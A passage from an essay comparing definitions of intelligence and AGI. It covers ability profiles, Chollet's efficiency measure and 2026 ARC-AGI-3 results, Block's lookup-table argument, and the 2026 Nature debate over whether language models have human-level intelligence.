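In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the latest published AGI score was for a model from the previous summer. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which presents the same framework, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That is true of its 57 per cent score, but not necessarily of the work that remains, because the ten abilities carry equal weight however hard they are to build. The remaining points could take much more or much less time than the first 57 per cent.

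The scale stops at human level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a model that could prove important new theorems would get the same ten. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale this way to describe one educated person rather than a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know. A machine that scores 100 per cent is at least as capable as such a person in every ability, but the score does not show how much more capable it is. A machine with a lower score can still be far better than people at some things, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is true of current systems.

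One could extend the scale by comparing a machine with more and more people. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does this by grading systems on the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. The top grade, "superhuman", requires outperforming all of them. This gives "above human" a meaning, but two systems that both outperform everyone get the same grade even if one is much better than the other.

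*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the ability profile for specifying exactly which humans it compares machines with, and concludes that the models tested in 2025 do not pass, because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. It also notes that the standard is ambiguous about whether performance counts if a person has to prompt the system for it. An educated adult often notices that something needs doing without being asked, but a system that only answers questions might pass every test without ever doing this.

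Adding up the abilities hides the gaps, because a high score for mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and once p reaches zero, a single score of zero makes the whole average zero. The calculation used slightly earlier figures, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58 per cent. Combining the results over a range of values of p gives it about 24 per cent. This is a reasonable way to reward balance, but an educated adult who could no longer form new long-term memories would lose a large part of the score, even though few people would say that person had lost most of their intelligence.

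### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in the knowledge a task requires or by training a system on an enormous number of examples. AlphaGo, for example, first learned from 30 million moves, far more than any human player could study. The resulting skill is real, but much of it may reflect the amount of data rather than the system's ability to cope with anything new.

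Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula is roughly

intelligence = the average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

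Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it began learning. Experience is the useful information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the test differ greatly from those in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach a skill of 0.9 at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both started with priors of 0.1, but one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Multiplying skill by generalisation difficulty and dividing by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.45/0.3 = 1.5 for the first system and 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 for the second. The first therefore counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although both play equally well.

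On this definition, a machine is more intelligent than a human if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to learn the same skills, and the definition allows machines to score far above people. The comparison is difficult because a person brings years of experience and whatever evolution built into the brain, and nobody knows how to measure either in the same units as a language model's training data. Chollet's full formula defines these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a machine either.

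Chen objects that children learn some things faster than adults, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that it declines with age. That depends on the tasks, since adults can learn tax law and small children cannot. Chen also objects that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This would be a problem if the definition measured speed, but Chollet's formula counts those data points as experience, which lowers the score. Chen's point about learning curves is stronger. One student may learn quickly at first and then slow down, while another starts slowly and speeds up. Which student is more efficient depends on the skill level at which the examiner stops measuring.

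### ARC and the results of 2026

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), designed to control for prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain an outlined shape and the second the same shape filled in with yellow. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that people learn very young, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Different puzzles have different rules, so memorised answers should be of little use.

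ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, has since released harder versions. Language models had almost mastered the second version by the time ARC-AGI-3 replaced it in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, the new version has 135 game-like environments. It comes without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. ARC Prize scores a machine partly on how many actions it takes compared with people, because a program that tried everything might eventually win without learning much.

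The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's revised figures. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game and passes on its actions. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so ARC Prize uses it for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context (the information a model has in view as it works). Managing context probably matters a great deal in a long game, because a player who loses track of earlier attempts will repeat them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* argues that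 the higher figure measures the complete system, not the model alone.

Which figure is fairer depends on what the adapter does. If it provides a general way of keeping notes, as memory or a pencil does for a person, it seems reasonable to count it as part of the agent. If its designers had tuned it to games like these, it would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition, and the system would rate as less intelligent.

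The number of actions is more revealing than the total scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has grasped how an environment works, it usually finishes within the range of human efficiency. The testers had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. noze quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra surpassed human performance on 96 per cent of the levels. That figure is hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7 per cent, so it presumably refers to the run with the adapter.

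These results are the best public evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do, and they overturned the evidence from the spring within six months. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains in the game. Under Chollet's formula, the vast experience Astra gained in training, perhaps including many similar games, should count too. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra is AGI.

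### Adaptation when knowledge and resources are short

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence as how well an information-processing system can adapt to its surroundings with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and computing power, has to respond before it has considered everything, and may meet problems that nobody prepared it for. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, never works under these conditions, so its perfect choices would not demonstrate intelligence by Wang's definition.

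Chen cites a survey in which 56 per cent of respondents, including AI researchers and engineers, agreed with Wang's definition, more than for any of the eight alternatives. But the definition doesn't include a way to score intelligence. Wang was interested in effort more than outcome, and a system that makes the best use of what it has may still fail. By this definition, a machine that beats a person only because it has more memory and data is not more intelligent. A fair comparison would need to give both the same resources, and it isn't clear what that would mean for a brain and a data centre.

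Chen thinks a definition based on adaptation includes too much, since bacteria adapt and tardigrades survive freezing. Wang could reply that a tardigrade survives because of how its species evolved, not because it processed information about the cold. The reply is less convincing for bacteria, which respond to signals from their surroundings.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) think that even Wang starts too late. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, they criticise definitions that take the agent, its environment and its goals as given, and argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with forming the problem to be solved. This fits much human achievement, where finding a good question can be harder than answering it. They instead define intelligence as the process by which agents and goals come into being, but concede that nobody can ever describe this process clearly. Their definition therefore gives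 no way to tell whether a machine is more intelligent than a person.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence and the dispute over generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to replace human-level generality as the goal of AI research. They propose aiming for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that humans cannot do at all. They would measure such a system by how fast it acquires new skills. Unlike the ability profile, this definition includes exceeding humans, and it doesn't require a system to have skills before they are needed.

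How fast a system learns can be measured by the time it takes or by the amount of practice it needs. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, by playing against itself. After about three days and nearly five million games, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It learned in less time than any person could, but it needed far more games than any person has played. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably be impressed by the three days, and Chollet would count the five million games against it. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so critics could still disagree about which tasks a system has to learn.

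The proposal rests on the claim that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, which is why they find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier than walking for a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since ordinary computers now play far better. They think people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

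Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They hold that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They accept that no brain can do well in every computable environment, but say a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

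Neither side's argument establishes its conclusion. Being able to compute anything in principle isn't enough to make something general, since an ordinary laptop with enough extra memory could do that without being able to learn anything by itself. But most possible problems have no regularity to discover, and no machine of realistic size could handle more than a tiny part of them either. If being general required handling most of them, nothing would be general, and the word would no longer distinguish people from a chess program. Carlsen's example can also support the view that people are general, because a brain that evolved without chess can learn to play it very well, while Deep Blue could never have learned to cook. If "general" means able to learn many different things without being designed for them, then people are fairly general but not especially good at each thing.

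The proposal's definition and its slogan are also in some tension. The definition requires a system that can learn to beat humans at any human task, but the slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialist will usually beat a system that has to divide its capacity between many tasks. The two ideas are consistent if one adaptable learner produces many specialists, but many people would call what that learner does general intelligence.

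### Six definitions and a seventh

Chen compared six definitions of intelligence using Carnap's criteria and found that each fails for a different reason. IQ is too closely tied to people. Defining intelligence as solving complex problems leaves "complex" undefined and also counts abilities other than intelligence. A person inside a strong, fast robot can solve more practical problems than outside it, but hasn't become more intelligent. Comparing rewards is unfair when a machine plays only for points and a person plays partly for fun. Chen rejects adaptation as too broad and learning efficiency as too far from the everyday idea of intelligence. Prediction is the best of the six, but by that definition a weather forecasting system would be intelligent, and someone who foresees rain and leaves the umbrella at home would be as intelligent as someone who foresees it and takes the umbrella.

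Chen's own definition therefore requires both accurate prediction and the ability to benefit from it. Two people may foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, and the other reserves olive presses early and rents them out when demand is high. By this definition, the second is more intelligent because she benefits more from the same prediction. Chen also distinguishes reactive prediction, such as jumping out of the way of a truck, from spontaneous prediction, such as planning a journey. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and changes as new information arrives.

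People and machines could take the same test in a simulated world. In Chen's example, a laundry robot gets a weather forecast and has to say when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in. The examiner checks the robot's predictions and then how wet the clothes end up. No current system has a score on such a test. Chen nevertheless concludes that current AI systems do not count as intelligent, because they do not predict spontaneously or act for their own benefit.

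That conclusion dates from January 2026, and the ARC results have made its first half harder to defend. A system that explores an unfamiliar game, works out the rules and wins in about as many moves as a person seems to predict the effects of its actions and revise those predictions. The second half depends on whether winning a game that someone else chose counts as a benefit to the machine.

Chen's use of everyday opinion is also questionable. Chen rejects learning efficiency partly because it would rank AI systems far above people, contrary to the prevailing view. If the question is whether machines could be more intelligent than people, a definition cannot fail simply because it implies that they could. In Carnap's own example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful, whatever most people thought.

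### One system under each definition

Whether GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than humans depends on the definition of intelligence. It comes closest to beating people on tests of learning within a new task. The answer is least clear for definitions that require every human ability or have no agreed test.

| Definition | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | More intelligent than a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Nobody can calculate its score or a person's. | Unknown, and dependent on the weights |
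| IQ | Its training data may have included the questions, and its abilities may not go together as a person's do. | A top score would place it above nearly everyone, but could not show by how much |
| Ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | It has no published AGI score. GPT-5 had 57 per cent, with nothing for long-term memory storage. | Unknown, and even 100 per cent would show only that it at least matches an educated adult |
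| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | It scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. | Roughly level or better within the games, but unsettled once its training counts as experience |
| Adaptation under limited resources (Wang) | It adapts during a game, but used far more data and computation in training than a person could. | No verdict without a way to equalise resources |
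| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | It learns some unfamiliar games quickly. Nobody has shown that it can learn to beat people at every human task. | Not shown |
| Prediction and benefit (Chen) | Its play suggests that it predicts the effects of its actions. Whether it benefits is disputed. | No, if Chen's January verdict on AI systems still applies |

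## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence

The definitions so far judge a system by its results, in some cases after allowing for the data and computing power it used. Many people feel that this leaves something out. A student who copies an answer hands in the same page as one who works it out, but the copied page is no sign of intelligence. The American philosopher Ned Block used this idea to argue against every purely behavioural definition. In 2026 several critics used similar arguments against the claim that language models already have human-level intelligence.

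### The lookup-table machine

Turing's test depends on a human judge, and judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when she thought of her father. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block recalls refereeing a restricted Turing test in Boston in 1991, where five of the ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a person.

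In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) therefore attacked a stronger definition that doesn't need a judge. It equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed person still has this capacity, and so does a clever person who plays dumb. The definition therefore avoids the usual counterexamples to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

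1. Typing speed and the number of keys have limits, so only a finite number of different conversations can take place by keyboard in an hour.
2. A very large team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's remarks make sense.
3. A machine could store this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark it looks for conversations that match everything typed so far, and again prints the next line of one of them.
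4. Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, so it has the capacity that the definition requires.
5. The machine is not intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

The team might write all the replies in the style of one person. Block suggests an aunt of his, whose nephew has brought her in to answer silly questions. If the judge asked for an explanation of general relativity, the machine, replying as the aunt, might tell the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

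Block's argument depends heavily on the claim that the machine is unintelligent, which he supports with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves into the other game, so that in effect they play each other. Onlookers think he is a genius until they learn his method. They change their minds even though the moves on the boards are the same, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that a good performance can mislead. Block concludes that he is using "intelligent" in its ordinary sense when he denies that the machine is intelligent.

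Nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller version stores only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's fifty sentences vary, but on the same figures it would still have to store about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

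Block thinks the size does not matter, because his opponents are offering a definition of intelligence. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, a married bachelor is impossible even in a universe with different laws of physics. Likewise, if "intelligence" means the capacity for sensible replies, nothing in any universe could have that capacity and lack intelligence. A coherent description of such a thing therefore refutes the definition, even if no one could build it.

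This is a good reason to reject the definition, but a much weaker reason to ignore conversation as evidence of intelligence. Nothing in our universe can keep up an hour's unrestricted conversation by consulting a complete list, so a system that manages it must use some other method. That method may well be intelligent, and Block's example doesn't show otherwise.

Longer tests do not help the definition either. The team could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and no person could take an endless test, because people die. One could reply that a person with unlimited memory and patience could go on for ever, while the table would eventually run out. Block accepts that this may be true, but the reply requires distinguishing a person's memory and motivation from the mechanisms of thought, and a strict behaviourist cannot appeal to any of these.

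### Which processing disqualifies a machine

Block's argument allows for intelligent machines, including ones that do not think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on very different principles from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for this reason.

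He objects that the lookup-table machine's processing is too simple. It lacks a "richness" that he admits he cannot define exactly, but thinks may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. A machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even if people had designed it. The table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had written the replies.

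A language model is too small to be a lookup table of this kind. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, and even a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers would have only one for every hundred of them. There are far more possible conversations than sentences. The model therefore cannot store a reply to everything a user might say, and must work out most replies by some more general procedure. Whether that procedure is rich enough for intelligence depends on what happens inside the model.

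In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, several contributors argue that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have seen. Another contributor, who has written a book on these issues, replies that interpolation has no clear meaning when the examples include much of the internet and can vary in a vast number of ways. He points to research that traces particular computations inside the networks, including those of "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story introduces a character with an invented two-word name, an induction head can supply the second word when the first appears again, although the name was nowhere in the training text. This simple operation is far from proof of intelligence,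 but it applies a general rule to new material, which the lookup-table machine never does.

### The cost of rejecting Block's argument

Legg and Hutter accept the consequence that Block finds absurd. They do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of prepared answers, so on their definition, the finite table that beats every human on Υ is more intelligent than every human. John Searle argued that a system could answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. Legg and Hutter reply similarly that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

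One drawback of Legg and Hutter's position is that intelligence no longer explains success. People ordinarily say that an engineer solved a problem because she is intelligent, but if "intelligent" only summarises how often she succeeds, that explains nothing. Another drawback is that a high score doesn't show whether the agent thinks at all. Legg and Hutter can probably accept both, since they wanted to measure what machines can do. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not to compare one thinker with another. One can therefore consistently hold that a lookup table could outperform every human and that it would not think.

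In practice, even people who care only about a machine's performance have a reason to look at how it works. No one can watch a system in every environment, so testers have to generalise from a sample. A machine that looks up its replies in a complete table of one-hour conversations will do perfectly for an hour and then stop making sense. Testers would expect this if they knew about the table, but not if they had only read the replies.

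Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. The lookup-table machine fails because each extra remark multiplies the size of its list. Block answers that accepting the amendment means conceding his main point, since it sets a condition on the processing inside. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. People may be unable to avoid it altogether, because human thinking might also become unmanageable on long enough tasks, while some compressed version of the table might postpone it enough to pass. Even so, the amendment seems useful for judging real machines, all of which have limited memory and time.

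Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside a person's head.

This reply works only if there is a difference in behaviour that Block cannot remove by improving the machine. One obvious difference is that the machine only exchanges typed words, while people also use words to deal with the things around them. Someone who asks for the salt, for example, will normally take it when it comes. But Block extends his argument to a robot whose table lists every possible sequence of sights, sounds and other stimuli over a limited period, with a suitable response to each. If the robot would act as a person does in every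 situation, it is hard to see what is still wrong with its behaviour. Ben-Yami's position then implies that the robot is intelligent, which is what Legg and Hutter would say. The alternative is to insist that typed conversation is too narrow a test, in which case a language model's success at it shows less than many people suppose.

### The claim that language models have human-level intelligence

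In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues applied the behavioural approach to current systems in a Nature comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and answered yes. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, is not the Chen who defined intelligence as prediction and benefit. His co-authors are the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks.

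They first define general intelligence informally as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then refine the idea by considering cases, from Einstein to imaginary aliens, without trying to draw an exact line. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no individual human has, nor do they require a humanlike mind or superiority to people.

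Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into levels of difficulty. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at San Diego reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because very few people reach it.

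The argument rests on a comparison with how people judge one another. People infer that a colleague understands from what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and they become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues see no good reason to treat machines differently, and note that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have provided. They also answer a series of objections.

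| Objection to calling the models intelligent | Answer of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They only recombine patterns from their training text. | This predicts failure on new problems, and critics who move the prediction each time the models succeed are being dogmatic. |
| They have no model of the world. | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. |
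| They know only words. | Language stores a great deal of knowledge about reality, and the models use it to help design experiments in biology and materials science. |
| They have no body. | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. |
| They do not set their own goals. | An oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. |
| They make things up. | People also have false memories and assert them confidently. |
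| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year. |

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* pointed out that some of these answers are weaker than others. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition, since they begin with the tasks that humans can do but call it a bias in favour of humans when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body. They could leave motor control out of the definition, but they would then need a reason that did not simply favour language models. Will Conner objected that if general intelligence involves forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, an oracle that never does so may be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

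The chess answer is the weakest, because two masters who play equally well need not be equally intelligent. Many people would say that the one who needed only a year to get there has more talent, and under Chollet's definition that difference in learning is what counts. Elisa Freschi added that an infant's experience of language is too different from a model's training data for the comparison to work. Chen and colleagues could now give a better answer by pointing to how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3.

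The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini agreed with the article, writing on Leiter Reports that its conclusion had been true for more than two years.

### Whether behaviour means the same in a machine

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He distinguishes what it is for a machine to be intelligent from how anyone could find out that it is. The charge is fair if Chen and colleagues mean their opening definition to settle what intelligence is. Someone who thinks a machine could do all the tasks without intelligence has no reason to accept that definition, however many tasks machines complete. But they can drop the definition and keep most of their case by claiming only that intelligence, whatever it is, is the most likely cause of such varied success, as people assume when they judge one another's intelligence.

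The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked this version of the case on Daily Nous. He repeated the lookup-table argument, then argued that an inference from behaviour to intelligence has to take account of everything one knows. A quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, unless one knows that many people have spent years making convincing imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. In the same way, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should make us more careful about what we infer from the text. Maudlin denies that this is a bias in favour of humans, or even of life on Earth. He would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

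Maudlin is right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence. For example, if a system has learned from millions of sincere-sounding sentences about pain, its producing another is poor evidence that it feels pain. The point has less force for problem-solving, because a correct solution works whatever its source, unlike imitation fruit, which looks right but cannot nourish anyone. A program that imitates the style of a proof will usually produce a bad proof, and a mathematician can check the steps without knowing who or what wrote them.

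Maudlin also says that a thing is intelligent only if it does something "appropriately similar" to what people do, and he would not accept any amount of good output as enough by itself. He concedes that nobody understands how people do it, which makes it hard to say which similarities matter. Block avoids this problem because he requires only that a machine's processing be richer than a lookup table's, not that it resemble ours.

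### Whether a known mechanism explains intelligence away

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as black boxes to compare by their outputs. Nobody yet fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so the explanation doesn't need intelligence. He does not rule out artificial general intelligence, but says that establishing it would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its cognitive behaviour.

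Suppose neuroscientists could explain every sentence a person spoke by the firing of neurons, the chemistry between them and the person's past experience. This explanation would be sufficient without mentioning intelligence, so by Vannacci's rule nobody would have a reason to call people intelligent. This can't be right, because the discovery would not make anyone worse at mathematics or less able to follow an argument. It would be more natural to say that the scientists had found out how human intelligence works. Similarly, chemists who discovered that water is H₂O explained what water is, without giving anyone a reason to deny that it exists.

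Vannacci could answer that people are the standard case of intelligence and count as intelligent whatever science discovers about them. That may be reasonable as a view about the word. Block considers a similar view when he imagines that human beings turn out to work like his lookup-table machine, and he grants that the word "intelligence" might be tied to human processing, whatever it proved to be. But Vannacci would then need a separate argument for why a complete mechanical explanation counts against a machine and not against a person, which is the unequal treatment Chen and colleagues complained of.

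The rule also sets a standard that no fully understood machine could meet. Every machine has a mechanism that produces its behaviour, and a complete account of that mechanism would explain everything the machine did, however impressive. A machine could therefore count as intelligent only while its builders did not fully understand how it worked.

The premise that the mechanism of current models is known has another problem. "Token prediction" describes what developers first train the network to do, but not the computations it has come to use in making its predictions, just as "evolution favours survival" does not describe how an eye works. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. Vannacci acknowledges that the models' internal complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace, but one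 would need to know those computations to tell a rich process from a shallow one.

A better version of the letter's argument would distinguish mechanisms that show a system is not intelligent from those that do not. Once we know how ELIZA used key words, we are no longer tempted to think that it understood its patients, because a few tricks were enough to produce everything it did. To reach the same conclusion about a language model, a critic would have to show that its internal computations are similarly shallow, not just that it has a mechanism.

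### Whether Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI

The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues made a different complaint in another letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the claim holds only if "artificial general intelligence" means something weaker than it historically has. They say the term meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others have replaced this with success on benchmarks, which developers can train for. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

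This dispute is partly about a label, since Chen and colleagues could give up the term AGI and still hold that the models have the kind of intelligence individual people have. The factual disagreement is about how well the models perform outside the tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems lack lasting goals, depend on people to frame and correct their work, and become unreliable when conditions change slightly. They cite medical studies in which models answered accurately even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had not used that information. The models then became unstable after small changes to the material.

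Their most interesting evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. Under identical conditions, the models often gave the same final ratings as people but relied on different criteria. When the evidence about a source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even after an explicit warning that the evidence was uncertain. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter described a similar gap on his blog. Law professors who study language models find that the models decide cases more like students than like real judges, and he attributes this to training on written opinions, which leave out many of the considerations that influence judges.

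Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare the models with pigeons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. No one concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Very different processes can produce similar outputs, so the researchers conclude that behaviour alone cannot show whether the process behind it supports general intelligence.

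This conclusion is in tension with their appeal to Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence only by behaviour. Even the pigeon example can be read as a point about performance, since further tests would soon show how little the birds could do with their skill. The news study also found a difference in behaviour once researchers looked at confidence and reasons as well as ratings. The authors' case is therefore strongest as an argument for wider tests, with unfamiliar tasks and changing conditions, and does not depend on the claim that behaviour is uninformative.

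If the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is read as a case for wider tests, new results could change it. When they wrote, models' poor performance in unfamiliar environments supported their argument. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of September weaken that part of it, though success in games shows little about whether a system has lasting goals or sound judgement under uncertainty. They also rely on economic forecasts, including one that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such forecasts are weak evidence about intelligence, because economic effects also depend on costs, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise. Chen and colleagues similarly reject profitability as a standard, because a person can be intelligent without being worth hiring.

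Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature article's claim to functionalism. But functionalists, as Block describes them, define mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on one another inside the system. They can therefore deny that a lookup-table machine thinks, since it has no interacting beliefs and desires. A functionalist would still have to look inside a language model before agreeing with Chen and colleagues.

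Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that intelligence is a single scale on which "human level" is one point. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns that would be unfamiliar in a person. If they are right, the same system could win the olympiad medals that impress Chen and colleagues and show the misplaced confidence that worries Quattrociocchi and colleagues. A person with those medals would usually also recognise when there was too little evidence for a judgement, but a machine would have to be tested for that ability separately.

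## Whether simulated thinking is thinking

Better tests can expose gaps in a machine's abilities, but some critics would not change their minds even if a machine passed every test. In the first form of the simulation objection, they argue that a computer program can at most simulate thinking, as a weather program simulates a storm.

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by their form alone, whatever they mean.
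2. A simulation of a thing need not have that thing's properties. A simulated storm makes nobody wet.
3. Intelligence is one of the properties that a simulation does not carry over.
4. Therefore a computer running a program only simulates intelligence.

The second premise, which hardly anyone disputes, is only that a simulation *need not* have the properties of the original. Some properties do carry over, as when a drawing of a spiral is itself a spiral. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and on whether intelligence carries over to a simulation, as shape does to a drawing, or is lost, as a fire's heat is.

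### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives the best-known argument for something like the third premise, though it is about understanding rather than intelligence. Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

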